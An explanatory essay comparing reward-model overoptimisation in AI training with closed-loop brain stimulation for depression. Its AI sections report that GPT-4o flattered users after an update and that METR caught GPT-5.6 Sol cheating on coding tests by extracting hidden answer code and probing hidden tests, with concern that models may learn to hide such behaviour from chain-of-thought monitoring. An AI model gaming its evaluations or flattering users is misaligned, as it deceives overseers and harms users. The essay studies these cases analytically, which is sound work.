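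Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far developers could raise the reward model's score before the answers got worse. Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated the scores of this "gold" model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for validation, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the gold scores of its answers.

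The researchers optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they train the model itself, step by step, to give answers with higher proxy scores.

To measure how much optimisation had taken place, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised and original models. It is zero when both give each answer with the same probability, and grows as they differ. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

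KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 6, and the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Writing d for the square root of KL and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
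- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how much the true score gains from optimisation, and β measures how strongly the losses build up. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. The best place to stop is where the slope of the true score is zero. For best-of-n this is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Once the gain has disappeared, the formulas predict that further optimisation will make the answers worse than the original model's, even though their proxy scores are much higher.

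Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The true score peaks at d = 2, a KL of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers and gains 0.8 standard deviations. Choosing from more answers slowly reduces the gain, which reaches zero at about 24 million answers per prompt.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different curves, which is normally a reason to doubt the fit. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000. Proxies held up better under optimisation when they were larger or had more training data. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

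The fall in the gold score suggests that noise is not the whole explanation, because well-behaved noise would only have slowed the rise in the true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the optimised answers became less and less like those used to train the proxy, but they did not test this explanation directly. They also calculated the effect of stopping several times to collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy. Under some simplifying assumptions, k rounds would add βd log k to the final true score but would not reduce the regressional part of the loss. An implant team could do something similar by retraining its decoder on recordings and ratings made during treatment.

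The experiment tests only the link between the proxy and the gold model, whose score the researchers count as success. The gold model corresponds to an implant patient's depression rating. The researchers acknowledge that in real training, people's choices may also fail to match what they want, and mention an earlier robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. For implants, the equivalent is a rating that improves while the patient's life does not.

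### What later studies add

Gao and colleagues used models of the GPT-3 generation, so their numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but the pattern has also appeared in newer methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied training that skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly on people's comparisons. With GPT-4 judging the answers, the reinforcement-learning formula still fit the results well, though a simple quadratic in d fit about as well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so removing a known flaw from a proxy doesn't guarantee that it will keep tracking the goal.

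Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution, that the average gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the amount of optimisation, measured by KL, and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. While K is the smaller term, more optimisation can help. Once K is the larger term, only more data can raise the limit, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

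Data raises the ceiling very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on increasing amounts of data, up to 300,000 comparisons, and measured the highest true score it could reach on 128 new prompts by picking from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A log M curve explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. The pattern persisted when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. They have not tested it with human judgments or with a chatbot trained against the proxy.

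The formula does not apply directly to a mood decoder, which learns from labelled recordings instead of comparisons between answers. But if extra data improves a decoder at a similarly slow rate, a team that wants to suppress its signal much more strongly will need more than a few extra days of mapping.

### A flattering chatbot

In both experiments an AI model defined what counted as a good answer. Commercial systems use feedback from people, and in at least one case users' approval led developers away from what was good for users. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon found that it flattered them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

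The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the chatbot's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

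OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery and went ahead because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user tests were a poor check because, like the new signal, they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. If training on that signal had led the model to please people in the moment, a test that measured whether people were pleased would make the update look like a success. The testers' unease didn't depend on those responses. For an implant, the same mistake would be to train a decoder on a patient's momentary mood ratings and then judge the treatment by those ratings. The UCSF team avoided this by using the MADRS.

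OpenAI's account is evidence that a model can be popular with its users and still be bad for some of them. It doesn't establish that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone caused the problem, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no measurements of how much each signal contributed.

### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies have optimised a proxy for much longer. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or spend at least two minutes on it. Twitter was using attention as a sign of what people want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested that assumption against what people said they wanted in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

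In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants then rated the tweets in a mixed order, without labels showing which set each came from, and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

Overall, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.27), but also a little happier (0.12). Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so engagement rose while people's stated satisfaction barely changed overall and fell for politics.

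This result is milder than the rise and fall in Gao's experiment. Milli and colleagues compared two timelines at a single point, so they could not tell whether engagement had once been a better guide to people's preferences. Their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally. There was a small gain overall, but one part of people's experience got worse.

The researchers then simulated an alternative timeline of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. This suggests that people's stated preferences are also an imperfect proxy, especially for anyone who thinks hearing from opponents is part of a good life. The simulation had only about 20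 tweets per person to choose from, so it can't show how such a ranking would work on a real platform.

### Cheating in a strong model

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol is evidence that more capable AI models still exploit the measure instead of doing what their developers meant. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

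METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to run code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

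The cheating made the result almost impossible to interpret.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. It also says that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, and it did not investigate what in this model's training led it to cheat. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating in its own documentation. GPT-5.6 Sol is capable enough to attack the test itself, whereas Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial Goodhart in their experiment because their models were too weak for it. They warned that their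 curves might not hold for stronger models.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see. It partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because such training could pressure the model to hide its intentions. METR says that if future models cheat much less, they may only have learned to avoid detection. More generally, training a model against a readout of its internal states can make that readout less reliable.

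### When a proxy survives

Some proxies hold up well when optimised, but we can't expect a complete guarantee that they will. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and others that, apart from trivial cases, optimising a proxy is certain never to harm the goal only if the proxy and the goal rank every possible course of action in the same order. No brain signal will meet that condition, because none will rank all the ways a patient's life could go. A proxy can still be useful in practice if its errors are small in the range where people use it.

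The size of the rare, extreme errors matters most. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. When the error is normally distributed, they find only a very weak Goodhart effect. But if very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, then among the highest proxy scores, a higher score can go with a worse outcome. The highest scores then come mostly from large measurement errors. A sensing lead that stopped picking up brain activity could cause such an error, because the device could read the missing signal as very low gamma, and so as an excellent mood.

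A proxy is also safer when its users stay within the range where they have checked it, so limiting how hard a system optimises can help. Acting on the proxy should also improve the goal, as lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, and those who benefit from a good score should have no easy way to change the score alone. Preventing such manipulation could be easier with an implant than with a language model that can search for the answers to its own test, but the depression trials have not yet shown that lowering the signal is what improves mood.

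Some people think the name "Goodhart's law" now covers too much. Manheim and Garrabrant say that wider use may have made the term ambiguous, and that their own categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about an earlier version of their scheme, objects to including the regressional kind, which is the error that comes from any imperfect correlation. Its author associates Goodhart with things going unexpectedly wrong, whereas this error is expected and unavoidable, but accepts that people may underestimate how large it becomes at the extremes. No choice of measure removes the regressional effect, which is why the critic wants to leave it out and why Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental of the four.

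The critic is right about implants. Every clinical measure is imperfect, so a law that applied equally to all of them would give doctors no reason to trust blood pressure more than extra heartbeats. If a patient's signal improves by two standard deviations and her mood by 1.8, the treatment has worked, and using the same word for the small shortfall in mood as for the deaths in CAST would be misleading.

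## How strongly an implant optimises its signal

In the reward-model experiments, a little optimisation improved the answers, but a lot made them worse. Whether mood implants run the same risk depends on how strongly they optimise their signal, which varies widely among closed-loop designs. The table lists four designs, from the weakest optimisation to the strongest.

| Design | What enters | What the system adjusts | What it minimises | Tested for mood, in the studies below |
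|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pulse at a threshold | A brain signal | When the pulse comes | Nothing | In people |
| Control to a set value | One or more brain signals | The current, every few seconds | Distance from the set value | In simulation |
| Automated search | A score for each setting tried | Settings such as current and pulse length | Whatever score the designers choose | No |
| Learned controller | Recent signal readings | Its own rule for stimulating | A running total of costs | In simulation |

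### A fixed pulse at a threshold

The UCSF implant optimises its signal less strongly than the other designs. If gamma is still high after a burst, the next burst is the same. The device never raises the current or switches to another contact, and its program doesn't score fewer detections as better.

Scangos and colleagues expected stimulation to "normalize the biomarker", but they did not build the device to eliminate detections. It logged an average of 468 detections a day (standard deviation 206) and could respond to only 300. The patient reached that cap on 81% of days, at about 19:40 on average, and the count did not reset until 07:00 the next morning. Even at the cap, the current was on for only 2% of the day. A device built to suppress its signal as far as possible would have kept stimulating through the evening and disrupted her sleep.

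The signal can still fall when an implant delivers a fixed pulse. *When neural implant meets multimodal LLM* (2025) describes a pilot trial of a similar device in post-traumatic stress disorder, in which patients' symptoms and excessive theta activity both fell.

The UCSF patient responded worse on some trials when the team raised the current to 2 milliamperes or switched to other contacts. This is weak evidence that 2 milliamperes was too much, because the team ran only one trial of each condition and she could tell when the current was on. Across most of the trials between 1 and 2 milliamperes, a higher dose brought more relief. Scangos and colleagues do not report whether gamma rose or fell on the worse trials. A fall would be overoptimisation, which means pushing a proxy past the point where the real goal stops improving, while a rise would mean the signal correctly reflected a bad setting.

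### Control to a set value

A set-value controller adjusts stimulation according to how far a brain signal is from a chosen value, just as cruise control adjusts a car's throttle according to how far the speed is from the one the driver chose. *Closing the loop between brain and electrical stimulation* describes the general scheme, in which the controller uses a biomarker as a proxy for the patient's brain state and acts on the difference between that state and a desired one.

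Fang and Yang (2023), in *Predictive neuromodulation of cingulo-frontal neural dynamics in major depressive disorder*, designed such a controller for depression and tested it on a simulated brain. The controller uses four readings, which are the power in a low band (3–7 hertz) and a higher band (13–50 hertz) in each of two frontal regions. Every two seconds it goes through these steps.

1. It estimates the state of the brain from past readings and past stimulation.
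2. It predicts how different currents, from 0 to 10 milliamperes, would change the four readings over the next several steps.
3. It finds the sequence of currents with the lowest total cost.
4. It applies the first current in that sequence and starts again.

The cost at each step is

(distance of the readings from their targets)² + 0.01 × (current)².

The targets are readings from the same simulated brain in its healthy state, and the second term saves battery power. The controller kept the readings closer to their targets than a threshold device did, and used less energy.

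The simulation does not model changes in mood. One number sets how depressed the simulated brain is, from 1 for healthy to 1.25 for severe depression, and it stays at 1.25 while the controller works, even if the readings come to match those of a healthy brain. Fang and Yang therefore show that a controller can steer these signals in a model, but not whether steering them would help anyone.

In *Delayed closed-loop neurostimulation for the treatment of pathological brain rhythms*, Wahl, Riedinger and colleagues (2023) go further and steer the whole spectrum of brain rhythms towards a target that the user defines. In simulations concerning psychosis, they raise alpha power and lower gamma power. They acknowledge that the method rests on the hypothesis that making a patient's rhythms resemble a healthy person's improves the patient's health. Wahl, Duprez and Hutt (2023) suggest in a shorter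 paper, *Closed-loop neurostimulation in real-time for the treatment of pathological brain rhythms*, that medical staff could change the target during treatment.

Set-value control optimises the signal more strongly than a fixed pulse does, because it keeps adjusting the current until the signal reaches its target. The controller doesn't keep lowering the signal after that, because the penalty increases as the signal moves away from the target in either direction, so the main danger is a badly chosen target.

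### Automated search over settings

In a third design, a program searches for better settings by trial and error. The usual method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model estimates the response to every possible setting and how uncertain each estimate is. The program then tries a setting that looks promising or informative, updates the model with the result, and repeats.

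The designers decide what the search minimises. In *Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation in a computational model*, Grado, Johnson and Netoff (2018) set the search to reduce beta power as fast as possible in a simulation of Parkinson's disease, so reducing that signal was the only goal. Designers could use the same method to reduce a patient's depression ratings instead.

However, mood ratings are poorly suited to this kind of search because they are slow and noisy. In *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) simulated searches over the strength and length of each pulse, with eight sessions of 150 trials. Standard methods often missed the best setting when its effect was smaller than 0.3 standard deviations of the noise. At an effect of 0.1, the best standard method found a setting with only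 22% of the achievable benefit, while a corrected version reached 70%. The standard methods also tested the extremes of the range too often, because the statistical model's estimates are most uncertain there. In a real patient, many of those trials would have been useless or harmful.

The UCSF team asked its patient to complete two or three surveys a day at home. At that rate, 1,200 mood ratings would take more than a year, while the same search on a brain signal would take 20 hours if each setting needed a minute of recording. Signals also tend to respond more clearly. In the 42 published studies that Dastin-van Rijn and Widge reviewed, stimulation and drugs changed physiological measures by 0.69 standard deviations on average and reaction times by 0.27. Both figures are probably too high, since the review included only statistically significant effects. Developers who automate the search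 will therefore have good practical reasons to optimise the signal, although that choice is the most likely to produce a Goodhart effect.

In *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods*, Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023) made this practical case for the VC/VS, where doctors wait weeks between changes to the settings and rely on patients' noisy reports. They simulated a search for settings that improve cognitive control, the ability to keep to a task despite distractions. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues (2025) applied the idea in rats, and said that nobody had yet shown reliable optimisation of this kind in individual subjects. None of these searches optimised for a person's mood.

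### A controller that learns its own policy

In the strongest design, engineers specify a reward and the controller learns when and how much to stimulate. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2023), Gao, Feng and colleagues describe testing learned controllers in four patients at Duke University. *Deep Learning Model Predictive Control for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) overlooks this test when it says that closed-loop devices tested in living subjects have used only simple methods, such as on–off switching and control in proportion to the signal.

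The last ten readings of beta activity, taken two seconds apart, enter the Duke controller. It then sets the current to a fraction a of the level the patient's clinicians had chosen, so it can never exceed that level. The reward at each step is

- −0.3a if beta is below a threshold
- −1 − 0.3a if it is not.

Once beta is below the threshold, lowering it further brings no reward, and any extra current is penalised. So the goal is fairly limited, even though the method is powerful.

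At first, the team collected data by stimulating at random strengths above a safe minimum. Between monthly visits it trained new controllers on the records of past sessions, and at each visit it tested two to four of them. The learned controllers used 20–55% less energy than continuous stimulation. Most comparisons of beta activity, hand movement, tremor and the patients' own ratings found no significant difference, but each type of learned controller ran for only 80 to 182 minutes per patient, so the team could have missed a moderate difference. The patients gave ratings only at the end of each session. The team left these ratings out of the training reward but used them to predict which controllers were worth testing next.

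*In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) proposes a learned controller for Parkinson's disease that would adapt to each patient without further tuning by a neurologist. That would save time, but it would remove someone who might notice that a patient was doing badly despite a good signal. Learning controllers do not always need an implant. Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, used one with scalp recordings and magnetic stimulation.

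The closest work on mood is a simulation study, *A Data‐Driven Closed‐Loop Control Approach to Drive Neural State Transitions* (Emonds, Herberg and colleagues, 2026). It used brain scans of healthy volunteers and of people who had recovered from depression, recorded at rest and during an exercise that made them sad. The researchers fitted a model to each of 60 people's brain activity and trained control policies to move the model between the resting and sad states by simulating stimulation of one brain region.

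The policies worked in the models, but their target states were not reliably defined. Emonds and colleagues defined "sad" and "resting" with a statistical classifier. In tests, it was right 94% of the time on moments picked at random from the scans, but only 67% of the time on separate stretches of the scans. A controller using that classifier on a patient would often steer towards the wrong state.

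### A toy model

A small invented example shows how these designs could affect a patient. Let u be the amount of stimulation, and suppose that

signal = 10 − u
wellbeing = 4u − u²

A lower signal looks better, and zero wellbeing is the patient's level without treatment.

| Stimulation u | Signal | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 |

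The slope of wellbeing is 4 − 2u, so wellbeing peaks at u = 2. It returns to its starting value at u = 4, and at u = 5 the patient is worse off than with no treatment, even though the signal improves throughout. A team that tested only up to u = 2 would see signal and wellbeing improve together, with no sign that wellbeing falls at higher u. The wellbeing curve has the same form as the best-of-n curve for reward models.

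How much harm a device can do depends on its goal as well as on the power of its method. A fixed dose that keeps u at 1 gives the patient three of the four available points and cannot take her past the peak. A set-value controller gives her all four points if its target is 8 but leaves her at −5 if its target is 5. A battery penalty like Fang and Yang's would hardly help with the target of 5, because at a weight of 0.01 the controller would still settle at u = 5/1.01, or about 4.95. An automated search that minimises the signal over this range also ends at u = 5. A learned controller with a reward like Duke's and a threshold of 8 would stop just past u = 2, close to the best result.

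No trial has measured a curve like this for a mood implant. A real curve might be nearly flat around its peak, or peak above any current that doctors would use. The formula also assumes that some stimulation helps. If the current only suppressed the signal, wellbeing would never rise above zero, whatever the design.

### The optimisation that people do

People do much of the optimising before the device runs. The UCSF team's more detailed decoder started from 246 features and had 35 labelled recordings. If all 246 features had been independent noise, the best of them would still have correlated with the labels at about 0.5 by chance. The team guarded against this with checks on shuffled labels and later recordings. When the team compared contacts for stimulation, the patient preferred the pair that was finally used and found its effect pleasurable or energising.

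Choosing among features could exaggerate how well the signal tracks mood, but it does not push the signal down.

Doctors optimise a second time when they tune the settings. Ramasubbu, Lang and Kiss (2018), in *Dosing of Electrical Parameters in Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Intractable Depression*, reviewed 29 studies and noted that the right settings are less clear for psychiatric illness than for movement disorders. In Parkinson's disease, Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*, describe trial-and-error tuning as slow and open to bias, and expect newer electrodes with more segments to prolong it. In depression, doctors mostly tune by ratings and by what the patient tells them, which keeps the process tied to how she feels. If they began to tune by a recovery signal like the one Alagapan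 and colleagues found, they could push it much harder than the UCSF device pushes gamma, because they can raise the current and the device can't.

Companies choose which results to present as success. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a company tests it on the seven depression scales that Fried compared, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the scales were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The real figure would be lower because the scales overlap. Naming one primary outcome before the trial prevents the company from picking the best result afterwards, but it can still name the measure that its device is most likely to improve. A depression score that leaves out work and friendships would suit a device that relieves sadness and changes little else.

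### How far the comparison with AI training holds

A reward model and a mood decoder both learn from a limited number of human judgments, and both become less reliable when optimisation produces cases unlike the ones they learned from. The comparison therefore helps us think about what could go wrong with an implant, but it is much less useful for predicting how severe the failure would be, because a chatbot in training has far more ways to raise its score than an implant has to lower its signal.

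A language model choosing twenty words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can produce 10⁶⁰ different strings. Most are nonsense, but training can still find unusual answers that the reward model scores too highly. The UCSF device responds to every detection with the same burst of stimulation, so it cannot find new ways to lower gamma.

Automated search would narrow this gap. The formula for best-of-n sampling gives a KL of about 2 for a doctor who keeps the best of 20 settings, and about 6 for a search that keeps the best of 1,200. Choosing the best of 1,000 chatbot answers also gives about 6. The formula assumes that each try is random and independent, which is not true of a Bayesian search, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. They still suggest that implants could reach the levels of optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied, if developers automated the search and used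 the signal as its goal.

The number of trials limits a controller that learns from mood ratings much more than one that learns from a brain signal. The UCSF patient completed 335 scales in ten days of intensive work, whereas a device that gave 300 bursts a day would deliver about 110,000 in a year. A controller that learned from each burst's effect on gamma would have plenty of data, but nearly all of it would be about the proxy rather than mood itself.

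A patient can also report that she feels flat or agitated, and her doctor can lower the current, whereas a reward model's mistakes may go unnoticed until someone reads the answers. This is a substantial advantage for implants, but the UCSF team chose bursts too weak for the patient to feel. She could complain about a bad week but not about a particular burst, and she might find it hard to trace a slow change to the device. Unlike a frozen reward model, her brain may also adapt to the stimulation.

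Biology limits how strongly a device can optimise its signal. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge point out that gamma power cannot fall below zero and that too much current in the wrong place can cause a seizure. These limits rule out the most extreme overoptimisation, but they do not guarantee that every permitted setting is good for the patient. The simulated controller could use up to 10 milliamperes, while the UCSF patient did worse in some trials at 2 milliamperes.

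Optimising a marker only weakly offers little protection when the treatment can change the marker without improving the outcome. In CAST, doctors had three drugs to choose from and stopped when one suppressed a patient's extra heartbeats. This involved far less searching than AI training does, yet two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. A six-second burst of stimulation that lowered gamma without relieving depression would fail in the same way from the first day, however rarely the device delivered it.

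## How the brain and the patient adapt to the loop

Once doctors have programmed an implant, it keeps responding to a given reading in the same way, but the patient may change. Her brain may adapt to the current, so that the same reading goes with a different mood. The current may also affect how she judges her mood, which would distort the ratings that doctors use to check the signal. And if a state of mind brings a reward, she may learn to produce it.

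### Plasticity and tolerance

Some of the benefit of DBS seems to come from slow, lasting changes in the brain, called plasticity. In dystonia, an illness in which muscles contract involuntarily, stimulation can take months to reach its full effect, and some patients keep part of the benefit for a while after the current stops. Patients can also develop tolerance, meaning that the same current does less over time. Some people with essential tremor get less relief from their implants after several years, though neurologists disagree about how much of this is tolerance and how much is the illness getting worse.

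Recordings from long-term implants suggest that the signal can change too. In *Association of Closed-Loop Brain Stimulation Neurophysiological Features With Seizure Control* (2019), Kokkinos and colleagues studied epilepsy patients with the NeuroPace system, which UCSF later used for depression. Bursts of stimulation sometimes cut a seizure short, but this was not associated with a better outcome. The patients who improved were those whose seizure patterns changed over time, even when the device had not just stimulated the brain. A detector tuned to the original pattern might miss the new one.

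In Parkinson's disease, the level of the signal has changed over months of treatment, but it has remained linked to symptoms. Trager and colleagues (2016), in *Subthalamic beta oscillations are attenuated after withdrawal of chronic high frequency neurostimulation*, briefly switched off patients' stimulation after six and twelve months of treatment. With stimulation off, beta activity was lower than before treatment began, and by twelve months patients also moved better than they had before treatment. Larger falls in beta activity were associated with larger improvements.

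If a patient's signal is 20% lower than it used to be at every level of mood, her doctor can lower the device's threshold to compensate. If the signal no longer changes when her mood does, no threshold will work, and the team has to find another marker.

There are only hints that the link between brain signal and mood changes over time. Beta power fell and later rose as Alagapan's patients recovered, and theta diverged from depression scores after long-term stimulation in Shanghai. The UCSF correlations were measured before daily treatment began. None of these studies measured the link repeatedly over years of closed-loop stimulation, so they cannot show whether it drifts.

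Tolerance would be easier to notice with the UCSF device than with a set-value controller. If each UCSF burst did less, gamma would cross the threshold more often and the team would see the count rise. A set-value controller would raise the current until the signal was back on target, so the tolerance would not show in the signal. In the toy model, where the signal equals 10 − u, a target of 8 takes two units of stimulation. If tolerance halves the effect, the signal equals 10 − 0.5u and the same target takes four units. If wellbeing still followed 4u − u², it would drop from four points to zero while the signal stayed at 8.

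But tolerance might weaken all of the current's effects equally, including the harmful ones. Four units would then do what two did before, and the patient would lose only battery life. When the dose rises, a doctor should therefore ask the patient how she is, because neither the dose nor the signal shows which of the two cases applies.

### A patient who wanted to be a little happier

A patient's rating of her own mood is not a fully independent check on the device, because the rating comes from the brain that the device is stimulating. Even ordinary recovery can change how people use a rating scale. A woman who has been severely depressed for decades might rate a mildly gloomy day as 20 out of 100 for low mood, because it is so much better than she is used to. After a good year, she might rate an identical day as 50. Researchers who study quality of life call this response shift. The predictions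 of a decoder trained on her early ratings would not match her later ones, even if the same mood still produced the same signal.

Stimulation can also cause hypomania, a milder form of mania in which people have unusual energy, sleep little, take risks and often feel sure that nothing is wrong. Doctors can usually end it by lowering the current.

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* recounts a related case, which the neurologist Matthis Synofzik published in 2012 with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins. The patient, a 33-year-old German man, had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety, not depression. His electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When he needed a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his wellbeing and anxiety from 1 to 10.

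| Voltage | Wellbeing | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day the man felt fine, but he wanted to be a "little happier" in the weeks ahead and asked for a higher setting, which Synofzik refused.

An automated search that maximized either of these ratings would probably have chosen 4 volts. But a high rating is good evidence that someone is doing well only if he would give a lower one when doing badly. At 4 volts the man compared the feeling to being high on drugs, and he might have given a 10 even if he had just lost his job.

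A patient's mood ratings can rise and become less informative at the same time. As an invented example, suppose that at an ordinary setting he gives a high rating in 60% of good weeks and 10% of bad ones. If good and bad weeks are equally common, a high rating means an 86% chance that the week is good. Now suppose that at 4 volts he gives a high rating in 95% of good weeks and 90% of bad ones. A high rating then means a 51% chance that the week is good, compared with 50% if he gave no rating.

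The man's rating of 10 was a poor guide to how he would feel after a month at 4 volts or how his work and relationships would go. A hedonist could fairly reply that the rating was accurate, because he did feel wonderful when he gave it.

### The case for turning it up

None of this is a good reason to dismiss his request, because he made it at 3 volts, when he was close to normal. He had also tried the higher settings, if only for minutes, and he asked for less than the maximum. Low mood and anxiety distort judgment too, yet nobody doubted his rating of 2 at the lowest voltage, and it would be inconsistent to trust patients' reports only when they are unhappy.

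Synofzik told him that people should leave room for natural ups and downs, so that good events can still feel good. He and his co-authors also pointed out that patients do not choose their pacemakers' settings. Nautilus answers that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own disposition. The comparison is also weak because a cardiologist can check the heart's rhythm directly, whereas a psychiatrist depends largely on what the patient tells her.

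The three doctors did not think it inherently wrong to raise someone's happiness this way. They objected that nobody had shown it would benefit him and that the treatment was expensive. These are reasonable objections to a permanent change, but much less so to a few weeks' trial at a slightly higher voltage. Refusing also had a downside, because the man soon stopped coming to his check-ups and nobody could monitor him.

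Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* discusses another patient with OCD, who was very happy with her stimulation although it had not reduced her symptoms. A doctor who went only by the symptom scale would call the treatment a failure and might switch it off. Her happiness could be a real gain that the scale doesn't measure, or the current could be making her easier to please. One way to find out is to try several settings, including low ones, and ask her at each which setting she would choose. If she still has the same preference when the current is low, it deserves a lot of weight, even if her doctor would choose differently.

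How often doctors will face this problem depends partly on where they stimulate. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who published the first study of DBS for depression with the surgeon Andres Lozano, targets the subgenual cingulate. She told Nautilus that the lasting effect there is gradual and has nothing to do with euphoria, and that stimulating the reward system will produce patients "who demand more and more current". Schlaepfer, who stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, a tract in that system, said he had never seen hypomania in those patients, who at worst felt as if they had drunk too much coffee. Both were defending their own methods. The site stimulated at UCSF, the VC/VS, includes reward-related tissue, and the patient found stimulation there pleasurable or energising.

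### Compulsive self-stimulation

Mayberg's worry has a precedent. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who controlled the current to an electrode in her right thalamus. Her doctors had meant it to relieve chronic pain, but she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations.

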